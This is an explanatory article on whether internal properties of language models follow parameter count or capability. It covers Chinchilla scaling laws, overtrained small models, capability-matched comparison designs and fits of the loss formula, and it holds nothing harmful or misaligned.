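# Overtrained small language models as a test of whether an internal property follows size or capability

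## Model size, training data and capability

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Researchers have found internal differences between large and small models, and have often attributed them to size. But large models usually also do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so these differences might instead be related to ability, or to the text that the models learned from. Overtrained small language models give researchers one way to separate these possibilities. Their developers trained them on far more text than their size would seem to call for, and some of them match much larger, older models on some tests. Researchers can compare two models of very different size but about equal ability, and check whether the internal difference remains. What the result shows depends on how closely the models' abilities match and on what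 else differs between them.

### What a model consists of

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer revises this list and passes it to the next. The numbers in the list are called activations, and they change with the text. The layers compute them using a much larger set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from Meta whose smallest member has 32 layers (its depth), hidden states of 4,096 numbers (its width) and 6.7 billion parameters.

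"Size" means the number of parameters, N. Researchers sometimes leave out the embedding tables, the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back, which changes the count a lot for very small models. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, trained a model with 60 million parameters in total but only 27.3 million outside the tables. The amount of training text, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. The same documents give a different D under a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

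During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The pre-training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the text. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5%. Two models' losses can be compared only if both are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, since longer tokens are harder to predict.

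Capability means measured performance on a stated set of tasks. A very common set is MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

An internal property is something a researcher can measure in a model's weights or activations. One example is the ratio of the largest absolute value to the median absolute value in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If the numbers followed a bell curve, this ratio would be about five or six. In many transformers it is far higher, because the same few positions hold enormous values, called outlier activations, across many texts. Researchers can calculate the ratio without grading the model's answers, so they can sensibly ask whether it follows size, capability, or something in the training.

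### The Chinchilla result

The usual estimate is that training a model takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the factor of six to about two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. A developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the number of parameters can therefore train on only half as much text.

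Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, building larger and larger models and training most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined how to divide compute between model size and training data, using more than 400 training runs on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their methods, they fixed compute at nine different levels and trained models of many sizes at each level, giving the smaller ones more tokens to keep total compute equal. At each level, the final loss plotted against model size forms a valley. Loss is higher for smaller models because they have too few parameters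 to learn enough from the text, and higher for larger models because the compute runs out before they have trained on enough tokens. The bottom of the valley is the compute-optimal size for that amount of compute.

As the compute budget grew, the best model size (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) grew at nearly the same rate, and two other methods gave similar results. The estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion.

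Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with a single large training run. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's hidden states have 8,192 numbers and Gopher's have 16,384, so the difference in size is almost entirely a difference in width. The models are otherwise similar, though the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the tokenizer and the data mixture all changed a little.

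Twenty tokens per parameter is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also points out that the rule comes from one model family with its own optimizer, tokenizer and data, so the best ratio for a newer design may well be different. The exact value hardly matters here, because today's small models exceed it by a factor of fifty or more.

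### Why developers train past the optimum

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of *training* compute. It does not factor in the compute needed to use the model afterwards, when every token read or written takes about 2 × N operations. Touvron and colleagues departed from the Chinchilla recipe for this reason. A large model may need less compute to train to a given level of performance, but a smaller one trained for longer will need less to run.

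In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated the total compute needed to train and use a model. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can reach the same loss and needs about 2.4 × 10²² fewer operations in use. The extra training reduces the net saving to 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the lifetime total. The calculation assumes that the developer can forecast demand and won't run out of text, and that equal loss means equal quality. For a model that gets little use, the Chinchilla recipe remains about right.

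Small models also fit on cheaper hardware (LLaMA-13B runs on a single graphics processor). *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a more recent argument based on repeated sampling, where a user runs the model many times on one problem. Each extra attempt takes less compute with a small model, so the compute-optimal choice shifts further towards small models trained for longer.

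Small models are now typically trained on far more data than the Chinchilla amount. Huang and colleagues checked the published figures for 257 models. The median for ordinary (dense) models is 1,040 training tokens per parameter at 1 to 10 billion parameters, and about 6,800 below 1 billion. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) mentions an extreme case, Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount.

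Overtraining means training a model on a high ratio of tokens to parameters. It has little to do with overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that its loss on unseen text starts to rise. A model can be overtrained by a factor of hundreds and still be improving on fresh text, and this seems to be the normal case. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any text, and its loss was still falling, though slowly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) remark in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that pre-training usually leaves models underfitted. Overfitting is a more serious worry once fresh text runs out and developers repeat documents. Even then, Huang and colleagues found that loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes in models of up to 778 million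 parameters.

### Why one family of models can't settle the question

Suppose some internal property, such as the outlier ratio above, increases steadily from the smallest LLaMA model to the largest. The table lists what else changes across these models, using figures from Touvron and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
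| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 6,656 | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 63.4% |

Across the model family, parameters, depth, width and MMLU score all increase together, while tokens per parameter decrease. A property that increases along the family therefore correlates equally well with size and capability. Adding more models from the same family doesn't separate the two if size and capability still rank the models in the same order. Capability is a confound because it also differs between the models and could produce the result by itself.

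A trend with capability may already have been mistaken for a trend with size in studies of toxicity, the tendency to produce insults and threats, although toxicity is a property of a model's output rather than an internal one. When Touvron and colleagues asked their models for polite completions, the toxicity score rose unevenly with size, from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues had found almost no difference between Chinchilla, at 0.087, and Gopher, at 0.081, though Gopher is four times as large. Touvron and colleagues suggested that toxicity might track size only within a family, since Gopher is larger than Chinchilla but weaker. The trend within a family could therefore be a trend with capability. This is a reasonable guess, but the two tests were not the same, since Chinchilla and Gopher wrote without prompts.

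Separating the effects of size and capability requires a small model that performs like a large one. Chinchilla had already shown that a smaller model can outperform a larger one. The first widely noticed case with an overtrained model was LLaMA-13B, which scored 46.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By the 6 × N × D estimate, LLaMA-13B used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. It was trained on 77 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

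The two models are less evenly matched than the headline result implies. GPT-3 stayed slightly ahead on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (36.7% against 35.8%), on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense (81.0% against 80.1%), and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions (57.6% against 56.4%). LLaMA-13B scored almost 18 points higher on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Both models' MMLU scores are also closer to guessing than to a good exam result. Still, roughly similar scores from models that differ thirteenfold in size were enough to show that size and capability need not go together.

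There is also cleaner evidence that model size and capability need not go together. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text, with the same tokenizer and basic design, and tested them at intervals during training. On 12 sets of tasks, models with the same pre-training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Since more parameters and more text both lower the loss, a developer can reach a given level of capability by increasing either.

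### Released models as a natural experiment

A natural experiment compares cases that differ in the factor being studied, where the researcher did not create the difference. The classic example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two water companies supplied houses on the same streets south of the Thames. One, the Lambeth Company, had recently moved its intake upriver, away from the city's sewage, and the other had not. Neighbours of similar means and habits therefore drank different water, and hardly any had chosen it with cholera in mind. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among Lambeth's customers and 315 among the other company's. Because the two groups of houses differed in little else, the water was by far the best explanation.

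LLaMA-13B and GPT-3 differ in size but score similarly, and no researcher arranged this. However, the two models also differ in other ways. Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available text, filtered it heavily, and adopted a different activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) and a different way of encoding word order. Du and colleagues credit LLaMA-13B's better scores to better filtering as well as more tokens. Any of these choices could explain an internal difference between the two models. A more basic obstacle is that OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers can compare its scores but can't measure its hidden states. Later comparisons have to use large models whose weights are public.

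Better pairs can remove some of these differences, but two models of different size and equal capability will always differ in their training. The small model catches up with the large one only because its developer gave it more text, better text or a better training recipe, and this may itself have affected the model's internal properties.

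## The comparison and what each result would show

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives a typical example of the problem. The directions in a model's hidden states that separate, for example, true statements from false ones can shift a great deal as a conversation goes on. This happened in Gemma models with 27 and 12 billion parameters, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. The researchers could not tell whether size made the difference or whether the smallest model was just worse at using context. A 4-billion-parameter model that used context as well as the 12-billion-parameter one would help settle this, and overtraining is one way to get such a model.

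### Three models and a fourth

The basic comparison needs an old large model, an old small model of low capability, and a new overtrained small model that is as capable as the old large one.

1. Measure the property in the two old models, preferably members of one family. If they don't differ, there is nothing to explain. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examined how five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, represent several time-related quantities at once. Neither of two key measures rose or fell steadily with size, so a matched pair would have nothing to test.
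2. Choose a new small model with about as many parameters as the old small one. Check that it matches the old large one on a stated measure of capability.
3. Measure the property in the new model with exactly the same procedure: the same texts, the same formula, the same rule for choosing a layer and the same numerical precision.
4. See which of the two old models the new one resembles.

The table gives predictions for a property that the old large model has and the old small model lacks. The last column is for a fourth model, a small one trained on the new data but stopped when it was only about as capable as the old small model.

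| The property follows | Old large | Old small | New small | New small, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | present | absent | absent | absent |
| Capability | present | absent | present | absent |
| Data and recipe | present | absent | present | present |

With only the first three models, the capability explanation and the data-and-recipe explanation predict the same pattern. If the property appears in the new small model, it may have come with the higher capability, or the new text or training settings may have produced it directly. The early-stopped model separates the two explanations because it has the new data and recipe without the higher capability.

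The conclusion in the bottom row depends on the two old models having the same data and recipe. Otherwise, a difference in either could explain why only one of them has the property. Developers often change the recipe along with the size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) points out that Meta's OPT models of different sizes also differ in batch size (the amount of text per training step) and number of steps. The conclusion also depends on the new recipe containing whatever produces the property. If it doesn't, the new small model will lack the property, and the result will look just like an effect of size.

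The early-stopped model is also an imperfect comparison, because it has seen less text than the finished one. If it lacks the property, the cause could be low capability or the shorter training run. To tell these apart, a researcher would need a small model trained for as long as the finished one but on worse text, and would usually have to train it for this purpose.

Some developers have released suitable early-stopped models. *Shades of Zero* (2025) used ten checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-7B, an openly documented model, taken between 2 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. But a checkpoint isn't quite the same as a short run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training, and a checkpoint from the middle has missed that phase. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 models from scratch, each with a learning-rate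 schedule fitted to its own token count. Their intermediate checkpoints showed the same trends with more scatter.

### A worked example

Most internal properties, like the outlier ratio, come in degrees. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Size | Capability | Data and recipe | Outlier ratio (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old large | large | high | old | 100 |
| Old small | small | low | old | 20 |
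| New small | small | high | new | 76 |
| New small, stopped early | small | low | new | 36 |

Size accounts for half of the gap of 80 between the two old models. The new small model is 56 above the old small one. Of that, 16 comes from the new data and recipe, since the early-stopped model is already 16 above the old small one at the same size and capability. The other 40, from 36 to 76, goes with higher capability (or longer training). The two old models share a recipe, so subtracting the 40 for capability from their gap leaves 40 for size. The new small model closes 70% of the gap, but crediting only the remaining 30% to size would count the effect of the new data and recipe as capability.

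This calculation assumes that the effects add, so that the new recipe adds the same 16 to a strong model as to a weak one. If they multiply instead, capability accounts for 46% of the gap and size for 54% on a logarithmic scale. The two answers are close here but could differ more in other cases.

Chance variation is a bigger problem. Suppose the ratio has a standard deviation of 10 across training runs that differ only in random seed. The estimated effect of size combines four independent measurements, so its standard deviation is 20, and an effect of 40 is only two standard deviations from zero. With one model of each kind, an intermediate result like this is weak evidence for any particular split between size and capability.

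### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

One small model that has a property is enough to show that the property doesn't require a large model, so this conclusion doesn't need matched models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compared models with 85.9 million and 0.53 million parameters on a puzzle about patterns of the form ABA and ABB. Both developed signatures of a symbolic mechanism, one that works with the abstract pattern instead of statistics about particular tokens. The mechanism therefore doesn't require even 86 million parameters. The smaller model took longer to develop it, but seems to have skipped the statistical phase that the larger one went through.

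This result is solid but narrow. These models had to learn only the puzzle, and a small model that also has to learn everything in ordinary text may never learn the mechanism. Finding the property in a small model also leaves open whether size makes it stronger or more likely.

A large model without the property shows that size isn't sufficient to produce it. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained a 52-billion-parameter model with settings chosen to suppress outlier activations, and the model largely avoided the problems that outliers had caused in other large models.

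If the new small model lacks the property, the result is much harder to interpret. It counts against the claim that reaching the matched score is enough to produce the property, but it doesn't show that size is the cause, because a small model can lack a property for several other reasons.

A researcher who tests a single small model might just have an unlucky random seed. Pythia is a family of models whose developers trained several of the smaller sizes repeatedly with different seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some of the smallest Pythia models learned a simple repetition task while others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it. These findings are about abilities, but the internal mechanisms behind them could well depend on the seed too.

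The new recipe might also suppress the property, which could be mistaken for an effect of size. In the invented example, suppose the new small model had a ratio of 25 and its early-stopped version a ratio of 5. The new small model's ratio would be far below the old large model's 100, as expected if the property follows size. But the early-stopped model's ratio would also be well below the old small model's 20, which would suggest that the new recipe lowers the ratio in all the models that use it.

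The amount and mixture of training text also matter. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a small model could still learn with more data and what it would never learn under the same training setup. They studied this in a simplified model that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for N features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task, and the best solution keeps the N features with the highest utility. The model should therefore keep a rare feature only if its utility exceeds that of the lowest-utility common feature it would otherwise keep.

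A larger N lowers this threshold, but a developer can also get the rare feature past it by making the task more frequent in the training data. The researchers then added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. So even where size matters, the required size depends on the data. If the property is absent from one small model, that shows at most that the model was too small given its training.

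### What to match on

If the two models were trained on the same corpus, pre-training loss is a good measure of capability for comparing them. Xia and colleagues followed six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through training. They found that models of different sizes with the same perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, made similar predictions and did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

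The exceptions included texts that the researchers generated by favouring words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned high probability and a 30-billion-parameter model did not. During training, the small model's perplexity on these texts kept falling, while the larger models' perplexity eventually rose. Loss is an average, so models with equal loss can still show opposite trends on particular kinds of text.

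An old large model and a new small one have usually trained on different corpora. Du and colleagues suggest comparing their losses on a public text, adjusted for vocabulary. The adjustment puts the losses in the same units, but one model may still have trained on more text of that kind.

A benchmark average is easy to get, but two models can have the same average while one is better at language and the other is better at recalling facts. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual recall, but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence.

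Similar averages also don't show that two models are equally capable when both score near the level of guessing. *ExpertLens* (2025) gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks as 27% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 28% for one with a billion. Guessing would score 25% or 50% on most of these tests, so both models may just be failing them.

Adjusting for a general ability factor extracted from many benchmark scores may also remove part of the size effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), two methods for extracting such a factor both produced one that correlated with the logarithm of model size, although neither method used size as an input.

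If the property is supposed to serve a particular task, it makes sense to match the models on that task. For the Gemma models, this would be a test of how well they use context. Matching on general similarity is not enough, because models that are alike in other ways can differ widely on one task. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three models of about 2.8 billion parameters with different architectures, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They scored 34.5%, 5% and 0% on recalling facts from early in a long passage. However, if the property is the mechanism that performs the task, two models with equal scores will probably both have it, which makes the comparison largely circular. The matching test should therefore depend on the ability in question without directly measuring the property.

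Dyslexia researchers have argued about the same design for decades. As *Developmental Dyslexia vs Poor Readers* (2016) explains, they compare children with dyslexia to younger children who read equally well. If the older children are still worse at, say, distinguishing speech sounds, that weakness may be a cause of the dyslexia. *Reading-Level-Match Designs* lists several myths about the method, including two that would be easy to believe about language models: that equal performance means equal underlying processes, and that all matching criteria are equally valid.

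### Noisy scores

Two models may perform differently even when the gap between their scores isn't statistically significant. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared two models on inference questions in African languages, and the smaller one scored 2.2 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 points in favour of the larger model to 8.3 in favour of the smaller. To claim a match, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

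Searching for a match makes the problem worse, because it favours models that scored well by luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true scores of small models centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, about what a test of 300 questions would give. A researcher wants a match for a large model whose true score is 60%, and picks a small model that scored 60%. Few small models have a true score that high, so luck probably raised this one's result. Its expected true score is only 56.4%, which is 3.6 points below the large model's. A property that follows capability will then be somewhat stronger in the large model, and the researcher will attribute the difference to size.

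One remedy is to choose the pair on one set of questions and measure the gap on another. The choice of test also matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, changed little between checkpoints but also differed little between models. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fluctuated more but distinguished the models better. A tie on HellaSwag may therefore be weak evidence that two models are equally capable, even if their scores are steady.

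### What a natural experiment assumes

Econometricians would call the way Snow's households got their water "as-if random". *As‑If Random* (2026) describes it as a claim about a mechanism, namely that chance accounts for who got the treatment once the researcher has allowed for pre-existing differences.

Released models violate this because developers choose size, data and recipe together. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) lists what else varies with parameter count between families: the training data, the instruction-tuning recipe (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests), the provider and the tokenizer.

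Assigning model sizes at random wouldn't fully solve the problem. If developers did this and chose everything else independently, size would be unrelated to data quality across all the models. But capability is partly a result of size, so among models with the same capability, the small ones would tend to have better data, which they needed to reach that capability. Matching on capability thus creates a link between size and training that wasn't there before. Sekhon and Titiunik (2012), in *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, use four political science studies to make the general point that some of researchers' comparisons are invalid even when nature or a government assigns a treatment at random.

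The comparison also assumes that a measurement means the same thing in both models, which is doubtful for measures that depend on the number of dimensions or layers. And it assumes that each model is typical of its kind, which is hard to check because developers usually release one run per size. Pythia is an exception. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints throughout training. These runs could show how much a property varies by chance, though perhaps not how much it would vary in a model with 7 billion parameters.

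Checkpoints also allow a cleaner match within one model family. A researcher can compare a small Pythia model at the end of training with a large one at the earlier checkpoint where its loss was the same. All Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so the kind of text can't explain a difference between the two, although the amount can. The match can't go above the small model's final capability, which in Pythia is low. An overtrained small model extends the match to abilities that the small Pythia models never reached.

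### Studies that come close

Literature searches turned up no study that applies the three-model comparison to an internal property, with or without the early-stopped model, though one may well exist. Several studies carry out parts of the comparison.

Work on brain alignment has come fairly close to this comparison. Brain alignment is how well a model's hidden states predict recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to the same text. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that it increases with size within one model family. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between brain alignment and the logarithm of size. But Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, scored 0.229, compared with 0.220 for LLaMA-13B and 0.227 for LLaMA-33B. A change in training had about the same effect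 as a 2.5-fold increase in size. Both differences are tiny, though, and the study didn't check whether Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-33B were equally capable or include an early-stopped model.

Capability doesn't fully explain brain alignment either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which models trained on only 100 million words came close to maximum alignment, and further gains in prediction didn't increase it. Part of the size trend may come from the measurement. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) found that larger models predict human reading times and brain scans less well once the analysis controls for their greater number of dimensions.

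The closest study is probably *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022). They trained models with 2 to 730 million parameters to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. On one dataset, all models above 9 million parameters came very close to this minimum, so models of very different sizes had almost the same loss. The internal property was flatness, or how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions, so a lower trace means a flatter model. To compare flatness across sizes, they treated each small model as a special case of a larger one.

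Among models matched on loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, so flatness seems to follow size. But this conclusion depends on the measure used to match the models. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on their hidden states rose from 40.4% to 50.5% over the same range. The larger models were therefore more capable by that measure, and flatness could equally follow capability.

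Training affected flatness even when model size was fixed. Models became flatter when training continued after the loss had levelled off. A 235-million-parameter model trained with an extra objective meant to harm its usefulness had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for a normal model with the same size and loss. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary language models, which Du and colleagues point out are far from their minimum possible loss.

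## How far more training lets a small model catch up

Each extra trillion tokens lowers a small model's loss by less than the one before, and the model's size limits how low the loss can go. A researcher who wants a capability-matched pair needs to know whether the small model can reach the large one's loss. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs gives a rough answer.

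### The loss formula

The formula predicts the final pre-training loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "She opened the". The second term, the size term, is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained transformer would have because it has only N parameters. The third term, the data term, is the extra loss from training the model with a finite number of adjustments on a finite sample of text.

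The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%.

The formula adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of training text, so training on more text doesn't change the size term. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this when they chose the formula, and it implies a limit on how much a small model can improve with more training.

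### Catching up with GPT-3

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 406.4/(175 × 10⁹)^0.34, or 0.061, and the data term is 410.7/(300 × 10⁹)^0.28, or 0.251. Adding both terms to E gives a loss of 2.002 nats per token. This estimates the loss of a model with GPT-3's size and training length, trained with Chinchilla's recipe and on Chinchilla's text, so OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3 would not be comparable.

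A model with 8 billion parameters has a size term of 0.175, so it needs a data term of 0.138 to reach a loss of 2.002. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.138 gives about 2.6 trillion tokens, or 320 per parameter. Training it would take about two-fifths of GPT-3's compute by the 6 × N × D estimate. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term needed | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter |
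|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.148 | 0.164 | 1.4 trillion | 105 |
| 8 billion | 0.175 | 0.138 | 2.6 trillion | 320 |
| 4 billion | 0.221 | 0.091 | 11 trillion | 2,800 |
| 2 billion | 0.280 | 0.033 | 440 trillion | 220,000 |
| about 1.4 billion | 0.312 | 0 | no finite amount | – |

Halving the model from 8 to 4 billion parameters roughly quadruples the training text needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss, and halving it again to 2 billion multiplies that amount by about 40. At about 1.4 billion parameters, the size term alone is as large as GPT-3's size and data terms combined, so a model smaller than that cannot match GPT-3's predicted loss with any amount of the same data.

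### Four versions of the constants

These answers depend heavily on the constants, and the published ones are flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have access to the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the Chinchilla team's fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. The early stop explains why the published confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had somewhat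 over 400.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit to the Chinchilla data, using only the 217 runs that took fewer than 10²¹ operations. The next table shows the GPT-3 example worked out with each set of constants.

| Constants | GPT-3's loss | Tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model to match | Smallest model that could ever match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.00 | 2.6 trillion | 1.4 billion |
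| Published, unrounded | 1.98 | 4.0 trillion | 2.0 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.01 | 69 trillion | 6.0 billion |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.04 | no finite amount | 16 billion |

All four versions put GPT-3's loss close to 2.0, but the smallest model that could match it varies elevenfold. In every version, the 8-billion-parameter model's size term exceeds GPT-3's by about 0.11 nats. The versions differ in how much of GPT-3's loss comes from its short training. This data term is 0.25, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08, in the order of the table. The 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-3 only if its own data term is about 0.11 lower than GPT-3's, which is impossible if GPT-3's is just 0.08, because the term cannot be negative.

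The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is more believable than the published one because it implies a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two Chinchilla methods and with Chinchilla itself. The original constants imply about 70. So 2.6 trillion tokens is probably too optimistic. The 69 trillion figure is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of only 0.018 nats between the small model's size term and the sum of GPT-3's two terms. The fourth version is based only on small runs, and GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as the largest of them.

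A model the size of LLaMA-13B would need 1.4 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3's loss according to the published constants, and 5.7 trillion according to those of Besiroglu and colleagues. LLaMA-13B roughly matched GPT-3's benchmark scores after 1.0 trillion. The comparison is loose because the constants predict loss, not benchmark scores, but it suggests that longer training was only part of the reason LLaMA-13B caught up, and that better text and a better training recipe also helped.

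### The ceiling on small models

GPT-3 is unusually easy for a small model to match because it was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. The formula also limits how far a small model can catch up in the more general case, where the large model's training was compute-optimal.

At the compute optimum, a small shift of compute between parameters and tokens does not change the loss. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the large model's data term is 1.21 times its size term, so the two terms add up to 2.21 times the size term.

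With unlimited text, a small model's data term falls to zero, so it matches the large model if its size term is 2.21 times the large model's. Since the size term is inversely proportional to N^0.34, the large model can have at most 2.21^(1/0.34), or about 10, times as many parameters as the small model. This limit is the same for large models of any size. It is about 7 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and about 5 with those fitted to the small runs.

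Real training runs stop well short of this. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median for recent models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model would match a compute-optimal model with about 22 billion parameters by the published constants, or about 30 billion by those of Besiroglu and colleagues. On the same data and recipe, overtraining therefore lets a small model match one roughly three or four times its size. By the published constants, a model 120 times smaller than GPT-3 could match it if trained on unlimited text, but only because GPT-3's own training was so short. The comparison therefore needs an old large model, because a recent one may itself be overtrained, which would make it even harder for a small model to catch up.

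In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang and colleagues express this limit using two losses. L_C(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters after compute-optimal training, and L_∞(N) is its loss after training on unlimited data. N_l and N_s are the parameter counts of a large model and a small one.

- The large model's advantage is *learnable via data scaling* if L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l) but L_∞(N_s) < L_C(N_l). The small model is behind after compute-optimal training, but enough data would let it catch up.
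- The advantage is *learnable via model scaling* if L_∞(N_s) is still above L_C(N_l), by more than some small margin ε. The small model stays behind even with unlimited data.

Both definitions compare the small model with a large one trained compute-optimally, but GPT-3 was not trained that way. By the published constants, a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would reach a loss of 1.83, while an 8-billion-parameter model would level off at 1.86 however long it trained. The smaller model could therefore catch up with GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it, but not with a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size.

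Huang and colleagues' argument for the second case seems to contain a slip. They state the same loss formula but give its exponents as α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51, when the loss exponents are 0.34 and 0.28. The values they give look like Hoffmann and colleagues' compute-allocation exponents, which describe how fast the best model size and number of tokens grow with the compute budget.

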